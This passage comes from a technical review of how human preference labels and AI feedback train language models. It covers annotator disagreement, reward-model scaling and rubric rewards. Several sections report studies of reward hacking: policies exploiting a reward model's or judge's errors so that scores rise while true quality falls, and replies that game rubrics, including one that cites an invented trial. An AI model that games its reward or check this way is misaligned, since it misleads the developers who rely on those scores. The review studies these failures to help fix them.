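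The less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points lower on average, so the inconsistencies did not cancel out. In the small samples typical of RLHF, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Hiring more annotators of the same kind would not remove this bias. Developers also could not easily screen out inconsistent annotators, because demographic and psychological traits did little to explain who was inconsistent.

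It is less clear that the consistent annotators were right. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent whatever the prompt, which could account for part of the relationship. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering annotators would produce a better reward model. Their result does show that the majority label depends heavily on which annotators are counted.

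### When several replies are acceptable

A comparison can also create disagreement by making people choose between two replies when they find both acceptable. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, avoided this by asking 20 Malaysian participants to mark each of three replies as acceptable or not. Three people judged the replies to each of 107 prompts. For 79% of the prompts, a majority approved at least two replies, whereas a method that picks a single winner would keep only one. Their example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

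Participants accepted 625 of the 963 replies they rated, or 65%. If every judgement were an independent draw with a 65% chance of approval, about 80% of prompts would have two or more replies with majority approval, close to the observed 79%. The result therefore shows that people often find several replies acceptable, but not that different cultural perspectives are the reason. The participants' written explanations are better evidence of cultural influence, though they come from a small group.

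Other questions divide people more sharply. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported continued privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous peoples) and 48% favoured equal treatment regardless of race and religion. A reply that endorses either position will displease about half of these young people.

### What pooling hides

Suppose that 51% of comparisons favour reply A over reply B. The Bradley-Terry formula then sets the difference between their scores at ln(0.51/0.49) ≈ 0.04. The same pooled data and scores could come from people who are all almost indifferent and choose A 51% of the time, or from two groups, with 51% of people always choosing A and 49% always choosing B. Either reply will do if everyone is almost indifferent, but if there are two groups, each reply fails about half of the users.

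Reinforcement learning can magnify the difference, turning a bare majority in the labels into near-certainty in the model's behaviour. Under the KL-penalised objective described earlier, the ideal policy multiplies the starting odds of A over B by exp(score difference / β). Even odds become about 73 to 27 with β at 0.04, and about 98 to 2 with β at 0.01.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that when annotators' comparisons of more than two replies are pooled, Bradley-Terry scores rank the replies by their Borda count, a long-established voting rule. This holds with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs. A reply's Borda count is the average probability that it beats each of the others. If 60% of annotators rank three replies A, B, C from best to worst and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, then B has the highest Borda count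 (0.7, against 0.6 for A and 0.2 for C), even though 60% of annotators prefer A to B.

| Reply | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score even though 60% of annotators prefer A to B. Without C in the dataset, A would win. The outcome therefore depends both on what people want and on which other replies the developers happened to include. This scoring also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, since supporters of A would do better by claiming to prefer C to B.

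Pooled comparisons can also miss how much a choice matters to each person. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers. Most of them are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. Most users benefit slightly, while poorer students lose information they badly need.

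Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons cannot always show which reply is best on average. But they also prove that pooling enough comparisons does rank the replies by average benefit if the differences between judgements are random and follow the same distribution for every reply.

### How large the loss can be

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average benefit pooling can lose. In their model, each person assigns every reply a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses between replies by the Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference in utility multiplied by a factor β. This β has nothing to do with the KL penalty. It measures how reliably people's choices follow their utilities. The distortion of a training method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method delivers, for whichever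 population makes this ratio largest. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

however many people take part. When β is 1, a person prefers the best possible reply to the worst possible one 73% of the time, and the bound is 1.08. When β is 5, they do so more than 99% of the time, and the bound is about 2.5. For some populations, any method would then deliver only about 40% of the achievable utility.

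More reliable annotators make the worst case worse because perfectly consistent choices show only which reply a person prefers, not how strongly. People who sometimes choose the reply they like less do so more often when they care little about the difference, so their inconsistency contains information about the strength of their preferences.

For large β, RLHF's distortion is at least about twice this bound, and it can grow exponentially with β when a limit on KL divergence keeps the policy close to its starting point. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, matches the bound. It looks for a mixture of replies that no other permitted mixture would beat in pooled comparisons, instead of assigning scores. Part of RLHF's distortion therefore comes from the training method, and developers could avoid that part without collecting more labels. These results are for the worst possible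 populations, so they don't predict how much distortion a typical dataset would produce.

### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to collect more labels for each item. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If labellers and researchers all made independent errors at the rate implied by 72% agreement, the majority vote would reach about 78%, so random error explains the gain well. But a stable split of opinion would produce the same numbers. The researchers usually collected only one label per comparison to cover more comparisons.

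Clearer questions also increase agreement. When *Safe RLHF* asked about helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose from 61.7% to 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety. This removes one cause of confusion, but someone still has to decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety. Written criteria don't eliminate disagreement either. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) had three doctoral students judge text, images and other media against a specific criterion for each comparison, and still discarded 15% of the items because the judgements conflicted.

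Discussion has produced some of the highest agreement. The researchers on the summarisation project agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Review can also raise agreement. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), at least two people reviewed each annotation, and the weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706. Discussion and review can both catch mistakes and reveal different readings of the instructions. It is harder to tell whether people changed their minds for good reasons or just gave in, and a small team of colleagues may agree more easily than the public would.

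*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that many leading models write replies so similar that comparing them can't show how people's values differ. Collecting more labels on such pairs would not help, but standard methods learned better from a more varied set of replies.

A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each reply instead of a single one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's comparisons, half of which annotators had labelled for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply above the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. Ranking replies by a pessimistic score, near the bottom 1% of the predicted range, reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell only from 68.2% to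 66.2%. This method lets the harshest judgements come close to vetoing a reply. That may be sensible for dangerous requests, but we can't tell from the data when it is fair.

Comparisons alone also leave the range partly undetermined. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that doubling every average score and every standard deviation changes none of the predicted choices. They prove that two absolute labels per reply, such as whether it clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one, are enough to fix the scale. In their experiments, these labels came from other reward models and language-model judges.

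Developers could also give different groups different replies. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) present a method for learning one policy for many overlapping groups from one comparison per person. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees, the method's distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

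The method requires developers to name the groups in advance and to know which ones each user belongs to. If membership doesn't help predict preferences, the bound that Gölz and colleagues proved still applies. The PluriHarms results suggest that demographic groups may be poor predictors of judgements of harm. Annotators' traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when Li and colleagues allowed the traits to interact, although tailoring safety models to individual annotators improved predictions. Separate replies can settle a disagreement about coffee, but not one about whether strangers may learn to make a weapon, because those replies affect people other than the user.

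### The price of a judgement

Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* earned $14 an hour for a task that took about 30 minutes and included 15 comparisons. That comes to about $0.47 per comparison in October 2026, within the $0.10 to $0.70 range that *Skywork-Reward-V2* estimated in 2025. The judging alone cost less, because participants also spent part of the half-hour compiling information about themselves.

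An automatic check costs only its computing time. As a rough illustration, if a processor core rented for $0.05 an hour, a one-second check would cost about $0.000014, and the human comparison would cost more than 30,000 times as much. A test suite that runs for a minute would cost about $0.0008, still several hundred times less than the human comparison. These figures leave out the cost of writing the answer keys and tests, which developers pay once per problem, not once per reply.

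The second premise is well supported on cost. The remedies make human feedback more expensive, since three labels per item triple the bill and reviews and discussions add to it. Harder tasks also require more qualified people. *HelpSteer3-Preference* required annotators to have a relevant degree to judge science questions and professional experience to judge code, and it drew on more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. If models improve to the point where few people can judge their work, there will be fewer competent labellers just as developers need more of them.

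### What more labels cannot settle

Suppose 60% of people think a model should refuse a certain request and 40% think it should comply. The majority of a random panel of 11 people would favor complying about 25% of the time, compared with about 2% for a panel of 101. Researchers can therefore learn what most people want by collecting enough labels. Collecting more won't settle whether the majority should decide, whether a strong objection from a few people should outweigh a mild preference among many, or whether the relevant population is the model's users, the citizens of one country or everyone its replies might affect.

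Someone has to make these decisions, even if only by accepting the standard training method's defaults. Once a developer has written down a rule, annotators can judge whether a reply follows it instead of whether they like it. Much of their disagreement over values then becomes ordinary labelling error, which more labels can reduce. Such disagreement therefore limits the scaling of preference training less than raw agreement rates suggest. Hard cases will remain, because a written rule can be as ambiguous as the word "helpful".

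## Scaling experiments with reward models and preference training

The second premise says that gains from preference signals level off sooner than gains from verifiable rewards. Researchers use the word "saturation" for three different results of preference training:

- a reward model's accuracy on new comparisons stops rising as its size or training data grows;
- a policy stops gaining from a fixed reward model;
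- true quality falls while the reward model's score keeps climbing, which is over-optimisation.

Over-optimisation, policies that stop gaining and reward models that stop improving call for different remedies. A policy that has stopped gaining may only need a better reward model, whereas a reward model that has stopped improving may have learned all it can from its labels. Experiments have repeatedly found the first two problems. The evidence that reward models stop improving is weaker, and a 2026 experiment that trained one model with both kinds of reward did not find that gains from preference training levelled off first.

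### The over-optimisation law

Measuring true quality throughout training would require a very large number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by treating the scores of a large reward model as the truth, a design that Aouad and colleagues later reused. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the labels. They then trained policies against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

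The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed

R = *d*(α − β log *d*)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. α sets how quickly quality rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gains shrink as the policy moves away. The curve peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is β*d*. The table uses illustrative values, with α at 0.5.

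| KL divergence | Gain if β = 0.20 | Gain if β = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 1.23 |
| 64 | 0.67 | 1.50 |
| 106 | 0.35 | 1.55 |
| 148 | 0.00 | 1.52 |

With β at 0.20, quality peaks at a divergence of about 20, and the policy has lost all its gains by 148. Reducing β by a quarter moves the peak to about 106 and raises it by more than 70%.

Larger proxies had this effect. In the reinforcement learning runs, α stayed about the same for every proxy size, while β changed smoothly with the number of parameters, so the researchers could predict how high the gold score would peak. They fitted a similar formula to best-of-*n* selection, in which the proxy picks the best of *n* replies. They based it on values of *n* up to 1,000, and it held when they later tested it up to 60,000. Preference training can therefore be predictable too, although the predictions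 include a decline in the gold score.

More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons four times did not help, but four times as many new ones helped substantially. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in 2026, a square-root-of-log law.

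The gold model labelled every pair consistently, so neither label noise nor disagreement can explain the decline. Random errors in the proxy's scores would not normally explain it either. If a proxy score is the true score plus independent random error, and the true score and the error are normally distributed with equal variance, then choosing replies that score one point higher on the proxy raises true quality by half a point on average. Quality would rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it would not fall. The decline therefore suggests errors that the policy can learn to exploit, like the systematic verifier errors that Egashira and colleagues planted in arithmetic tasks.

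### Ensembles and direct methods

One remedy for over-optimisation is to train several reward models and trust a score only when they agree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2024), using the gold-model design with 25% of the labels wrong. Taking the lowest score in the ensemble for each reply, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, nearly eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-*n* selection, but in reinforcement learning the method also needed a small KL penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that the remedy fails when all the reward models make the same mistake.

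Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty alone was less effective. It acted like stopping training early and did not raise the gold score at any given KL divergence, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Developers can also skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, by minimising

−log σ( β [ log(π(*y*⁺)/π₀(*y*⁺)) − log(π(*y*⁻)/π₀(*y*⁻)) ] )

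Here *y*⁺ is the preferred reply, *y*⁻ is the rejected one, π is the policy in training, π₀ is the starting policy and σ is the logistic function. This β controls how close the policy stays to π₀. The loss falls as the ratio π/π₀ rises for the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, so the policy in effect serves as its own reward model.

DPO and related methods do not prevent over-optimisation. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found similar declines at high divergence with these methods, sometimes before training had completed one pass through the data.

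### Wrong labels in reward-model training

Human labels contain errors, unlike the labels Gao and colleagues used. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped the preferred and rejected replies in a growing share of Anthropic's published comparisons and trained reward models on the altered data. Accuracy fell slowly. For a model with 86 million parameters, it dropped by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels swapped and was still above 61% with 30% swapped.

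The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected replies shrank much faster. With the small model, it halved when 16% of the labels were wrong, and with a 2-billion-parameter model, when 33% were. Wu describes this as halving the reward signal, which probably overstates the harm. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model trained on labels that are wrong 30% of the time should never give a reply more than a 70% probability of being preferred, which limits the gap to ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. A smaller gap doesn't change which reply scores higher, but it weakens the reward relative to a fixed KL penalty, so a developer would have to adjust the penalty.

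A test of best-of-*n* selection, with up to 64 replies per prompt, measured the harm more directly. The gain in quality shrank as Wu swapped more labels and disappeared when half were swapped, which leaves the labels with no information. Yet even the reward model trained on those labels gave the selected replies higher scores as *n* grew, so a developer watching only that score would have thought the replies were improving.

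The harm also depended on which labels were wrong. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the narrowest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping those on the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact. People probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs, so experiments that spread errors evenly may underestimate the harm. But Wu's test reversed all the close pairs, whereas people who are unsure get some of them right.

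Safety judgements may tolerate noise relatively well. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced half of the training labels with random ones, and average accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, fell from 84.3% to 75.7%. Accuracy on the safety questions was 89.7% without noise and stayed between 74.3% and 89.5% in every noisy condition except the one where all labels were random. This is some evidence against the claim that preferences about values are always noisier than other preferences.

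### Fifteen million forum votes

If a shortage of comparisons is the main limit on reward models, adding many more should keep improving them. Wang, Lin and colleagues (*WorldPM*, 2025) tested this with votes from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. They paired answers to the same question and treated the one with more net votes as preferred. They then trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million of these comparisons, without repeating any.

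They measured how well each model predicted the preferred reply on 12 other sets of comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry loss (lower is better).

| Type of test | What the model had to recognise | Effect of more training data |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (3 sets) | Well-written replies that contain errors, miss the point or leave something out | Loss fell as a power law at every model size |
| Objective (6 sets) | Correct answers in mathematics, code, general knowledge and instruction following | Loss fell on all sets for the 72-billion model, on some for the 7-billion model and on none for the 1.5-billion model |
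| Subjective (3 sets) | The reply that users, trained annotators or GPT-4 preferred | Loss soon levelled off or rose |

Wang and colleagues suggest that the subjective tests partly reward style. As training continued, their models relied less on length and formatting, while some of the people and models that had labelled the tests still favoured long, heavily formatted replies. To check this, they adjusted the results for length, lists, headings and bold text. The adjustment had a large effect on the comparisons by users and by GPT-4, and the effect grew with training. After the adjustment, larger models did better, although the 72-billion-parameter model remained slightly behind the 7-billion one on GPT-4's judgements.

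Style cannot be the whole explanation. Adjusting for style hardly changed the results on HelpSteer2, the test set from trained annotators, and even with the adjustment, more training data did not improve results on any of the subjective tests. Wang and colleagues call this an open question.

Disagreement between annotators could explain a plateau. If 25% of the labels in a test unpredictably go against the majority, even a perfect model has an average loss of 0.56, which leaves little room to improve on the 0.69 from guessing. On a maths test, the loss can fall almost to zero.

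A rising loss needs another explanation, and a likely one is that StackExchange voters' preferences differ from those of the people and models that labelled the tests. When the researchers used their 72-billion-parameter model to pick the best of 256 replies, the results on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges replies to chat prompts, peaked after 600,000 training comparisons. On Arena-Hard, a similar test whose judge is instructed to value concise answers, the results improved until about 10 million comparisons. The replies the models picked became shorter as training continued, which suited Arena-Hard's judge better than AlpacaEval's.

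A small number of labels from the right source can correct such a mismatch. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 72-billion-parameter models on about 7,000 comparisons from HelpSteer2 and tested how well they predicted chatbot users' preferences. An ordinary language model reached 64.8% accuracy, and one first trained on forum votes reached 66.7%. When the models were fine-tuned on a different set of 800,000 comparisons instead, the figures were 68.1% and 68.9%. The models had therefore learned something useful about subjective preferences from the votes, even though the earlier tests didn't show it.

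These results suggest that adding more of one group's preferences does not keep improving predictions of another group's. They do not show that values fail to scale. The subjective tests measure which reply people like, and none of the 12 sets was a safety test. Detection of fluent replies that contain false statements improved steadily with data, and this skill is arguably closer to honesty than predicting which chatbot reply a user will choose.

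Reward models can also scale smoothly on tasks that need no human labels. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), the reward models' loss on telling policies apart fell as a power law in both model size and compute. That loss does not directly measure agreement with people.

### When policies stop gaining

A better reward model is useful only if a policy can learn from it. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does RLHF Scale?* with policies of 9, 32 and about 200 billion parameters. They varied the size of the reward model, the number of training prompts and the number of replies the policy generated for each prompt.

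The 9-billion-parameter policy began with an average score of 50.7 on five benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. Its scores after training with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm introduced earlier, were:

| Size of reward model | 4 replies per prompt | 16 replies per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| 32 billion | 53.5 | 53.6 |

Quadrupling the number of replies added 0.7 points with the smaller reward model and 0.1 with the larger one. More prompts did not help much either. Most of the improvement came early in training, and scores then flattened while the reward kept rising.

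Larger policies also gained less. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on three reasoning benchmarks fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest. Hou and colleagues saw the same trend with a 200-billion-parameter reward model, so the size mismatch between policy and reward model cannot fully explain the trend. Larger policies also start with higher scores, which leaves less room for improvement.

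The study is weak evidence about values. About 60% of its data came from mathematics and code, where the reward model learned from both preferences and correctness labels, and most of the benchmarks tested reasoning. The plateau it found mainly shows that a learned reward model can stop being useful even on checkable problems. On AlignBench, the one chat benchmark, the smaller reward model gave better results than the larger one, perhaps because the larger one had fitted noise in the preference data.

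In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance added 5 million newly collected prompts to an original 1 million. Performance was no better than with the original prompts alone, and it declined after about 3,500 steps.

Their reward model compared each reply with a reference answer. On about 90% of the new prompts, it scored the policy's reply above the reference. The researchers read the high-scoring replies and found that many were worse than the reference and had scored well because of superficial patterns.

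Shen and colleagues then kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores and trained on mathematics and code first. For a model of about 150 billion parameters, this raised the overall score on a hard test set from 34.0 to 35.4, and human evaluators' ratings from 64.4 to 67.6. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts made results worse. They conclude that good prompts are scarce. But the larger selections also included higher-scoring prompts, which the team had already linked to gaming, so the result doesn't show that more prompts of equal quality would do harm.

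Their training run also allows a rare comparison of different rewards within one policy. Scores improved throughout the run on tasks with verifiers, until about step 2,800 on tasks where a reward model compared replies with known correct answers, and only until about step 2,100 on tasks that relied on learned preferences. The second premise predicts this order. However, the tasks differed as well as the rewards, and creative writing might level off sooner than programming under any reward.

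### Reward models that write their verdicts

Many recent reward models are generative, meaning they read two replies and write which one is better, sometimes after reasoning about the choice. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested these models as judges of creative writing. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold model to predict votes on Reddit stories, and it reached 79% accuracy. The gold model then labelled comparisons for judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Policies with up to 8 billion parameters wrote new pairs of stories throughout training, and the judges chose one story from each pair.

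Larger judges produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. For judges that gave a verdict without reasoning, each doubling of judge size went with a gain of about 136 Elo points for the policy, enough to win about 69% of comparisons against the policy trained with the smaller judge. The researchers fitted this trend to only 16 combinations of judge and policy and did not test it on new ones. Even so, it suggests that the benefit of larger reward models is not always as modest as Hou and colleagues found.

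More accurate judges did not always train better policies. At every size, judges that reasoned before judging agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed test set. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies reached a higher peak when trained by judges that didn't reason. Training a reasoning judge for longer could also make it more accurate but worse at training policies. One version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. A developer who tracks only the accuracy of reward models could therefore see progress when policies haven't improved, or miss a change that improves them.

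The results depend heavily on the gold model, which also judged without reasoning. Raychev and colleagues asked another language model to compare 80 pairs of stories, and it chose the story from the policy trained with a non-reasoning judge in 42, about as many as expected by chance. Stories with obvious faults could also get high gold scores. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated policy began with the same line.

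*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about reasoning. Policies trained with small non-reasoning judges earned higher and higher scores from those judges while their quality, as rated by a much larger model, collapsed. Policies trained with reasoning judges also declined, but from a higher peak and by less. The two studies used different gold models, so their results don't establish which type of judge is safer to train against.

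Larger policies can gain more from preference training than smaller ones. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) used comparisons based on written criteria as the reward. After training, a model with 0.6 billion parameters beat its starting version 54.6% of the time, and a model with 14 billion parameters beat its starting version 75.2% of the time. Hou and colleagues found that larger policies gained less, but they measured gains in benchmark scores, which leave strong models less room to improve.

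### Both rewards on one model

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) came closest to a fair comparison. The researchers trained the same 4-billion-parameter base model with a verifier or a reward model, using the same algorithm, 5,000 prompts and the same number of training steps. The prompts were either maths problems or open-ended chat requests.

| Training | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
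|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths prompts, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths prompts, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The first two columns of scores are for mathematics and the last two are for conversation. The reward model was never given a correct answer, but it produced gains in mathematics most of the way to the verifier's, even when the policy trained only on chat prompts. The verifier helped less with conversation.

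Yin and colleagues also varied the number of prompts. 1,000 prompts were enough for most of the gains on checkable tasks, while gains in conversation kept growing with more chat prompts and proportionally more training. The verifiable gains flattened first in this experiment, contrary to the second premise.

But the experiment was very small. Each run took about 21 to 27 GPU-hours, compared with 100,000 for the longest ScaleRL run, and may have ended before over-optimisation or the slower gains from verifiable rewards could appear. The base model came from the Qwen family, whose maths scores can rise even with random rewards. A language model judged the conversations and may have shared some of the reward model's preferences. The comparison also leaves out the resources needed to train the reward model and collect its labels.

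Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found a less favourable result for judged rewards. Wang trained two small policies on school maths problems, with rewards from language models that judged whether each solution was correct without seeing the answer. Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points, although the judges accepted more and more solutions. With one judge of 1 billion parameters, the smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained 5.4 points. The smaller policy made no detectable gain with either reward.

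The quality of the judge may explain much of the difference between the two experiments. Yin and colleagues used a specialised reward model with 8 billion parameters, while Wang used general-purpose models as judges, many of them smaller. Within each model family, Wang's larger judges also accepted fewer wrong solutions by the end of training.

ScaleRL fitted a curve to the first half of a long run and used it to predict the second half. None of these preference studies did the same. Gao and colleagues made successful predictions, but as a function of KL divergence rather than compute. KL divergence can't stand in for compute, because reinforcement learning uses far more of it than best-of-*n* selection to reach the same quality. ScaleRL could also check answers exactly, while most of the preference studies relied on another model to measure quality.

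A stronger test would extend Yin and colleagues' design to several much larger budgets and have people judge the results. It would also need a version in which developers keep updating the reward model with comparisons of the policy's latest replies. To provide evidence about values, it would have to measure honesty and refusals as well as how much people like the replies.

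## Experiments that replace human labels with AI feedback

A reward model needs fresh comparisons as the policy changes, and people supply them slowly. A language model can judge the replies instead, getting through millions of them during training. This bears on the second premise because it removes most of the limit that comes from cost, and on the third because developers can write down the values they want instead of collecting examples of them. AI feedback has produced substantial gains on tasks that no program can check. But language-model judges tend to share mistakes, and policies can learn to exploit those mistakes, so more AI labels do not remove the limit that comes from error.

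### Comparing replies under written principles

The best-known early version is *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which the company Anthropic trained an assistant to avoid harm without any human labels for harm. The model first criticised and rewrote its own replies, and Anthropic fine-tuned it on the rewritten versions. The next stage, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), worked as follows:

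1. Researchers wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution".
2. The policy wrote two replies to a prompt.
3. A language model read the prompt, both replies and one of the principles, and judged which reply fitted the principle better.
4. The probabilities that it gave the two options became the label. If it put 80% on reply A, the reward model learned to predict an 80% preference for A.
5. The reward model trained on these labels together with human comparisons of helpfulness, and reinforcement learning then continued as in RLHF.

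The method does not refute the third premise, because it still used preference comparisons and people still supplied those about helpfulness. It did make the values easier to change, since a developer who revises a principle can generate new labels without briefing annotators again and waiting for their work. *Constitutional AI* gives this as one of its motives, along with making the principles more transparent and reducing evasive replies.

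### Scoring against a rubric

A principle such as "avoid harm" applies to every prompt, while a rubric can list what a good reply to one particular prompt should contain. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics of 7 to 20 items, which a language model wrote for each prompt. A second model judged the policy's replies, and the reward was

R = Σ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ

where *w*ⱼ is the weight of item *j*, and *c*ⱼ is 1 if the judge decides that the reply meets the item and 0 if not. A rubric with a single item that a program can check gives an ordinary verifiable reward.

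Suppose a developer wants a model to be honest about uncertainty, and a user asks whether a daily glass of red wine is good for the heart. The items below are illustrative, but the weights come from Gunjal and colleagues, who gave essential items 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls to avoid 0.9.

| Item | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that studies have not settled whether moderate drinking protects the heart | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
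| Explains that moderate drinkers differ from non-drinkers in other ways | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions that alcohol raises the risk of some cancers | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests asking a doctor | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Avoids presenting a benefit as proven | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |

Reply A gets a reward of 3.3/3.6, or about 0.92, and reply B gets 1. Suppose reply B also cites a clinical trial that never took place. No item covers invented sources, so the less honest reply still gets the higher reward.

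The rubric checks for visible signs of honesty, such as admitting doubt and explaining it, but not whether the doubt matches the model's real chance of being wrong. The calibration reward of Damani and colleagues could test this because it had an answer key. If most rubrics in the training set reward admissions of doubt, the policy may also learn to hedge on questions that have clear answers. The developer could add an item about invented sources, but nobody can list in advance every way to mislead a reader.

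### Gains outside mathematics and code

Gunjal and colleagues used rubric rewards to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. They tested the model on 1,000 other HealthBench prompts.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers to imitate, without reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
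| Judge's overall mark | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall mark, with a reference answer to consult | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

The best rubrics raised the result by 12 points over a simple overall mark. The model's rubrics did as well as the physicians', but only when it could consult reference answers. Rubrics it wrote without them were barely better than an overall mark from a judge that had a reference answer, so expert knowledge still mattered even though a model could turn it into criteria. In a separate experiment, a fixed list of generic criteria worked less well than a rubric for each prompt.

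Rubric training also beat training on overall marks by up to 7% in relative terms on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions with checkable answers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* also describes an experiment in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions worked better than using either alone.

These results show that training signals without an answer key can produce large gains, and this counts against a strict version of the second premise. But HealthBench is itself a rubric-based test, and Gunjal and colleagues used the same small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, as the judge in training and in their main evaluations. Some of the improvement could come from learning what that judge accepts.

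### How policies exploit rubrics

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility with two training judges, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, which cost substantially more to run. A panel of three leading models from different developers checked their verdicts. On replies from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the panel's majority on 17% of medical items and 24% of science items, while GPT-OSS-120B disagreed on about 8% of each.

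The researchers then looked at items that the training judge had only just begun to credit. With the weaker judge, the share of this new credit that all three panel models rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upwards. The policy trained with the weaker judge reached its best HealthBench score, 0.293, at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended, with a score of 0.316.

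Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. They gave credit to replies that met only part of a rubric item, implied something without stating it, or were merely on the right topic. The stronger judge made these mistakes less often, but it could not correct flaws in the rubric itself. When the panel models compared medical replies using the rubrics, they chose the policy trained with the stronger judge over the untrained one for 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubrics they chose the untrained policy for 78.4%.

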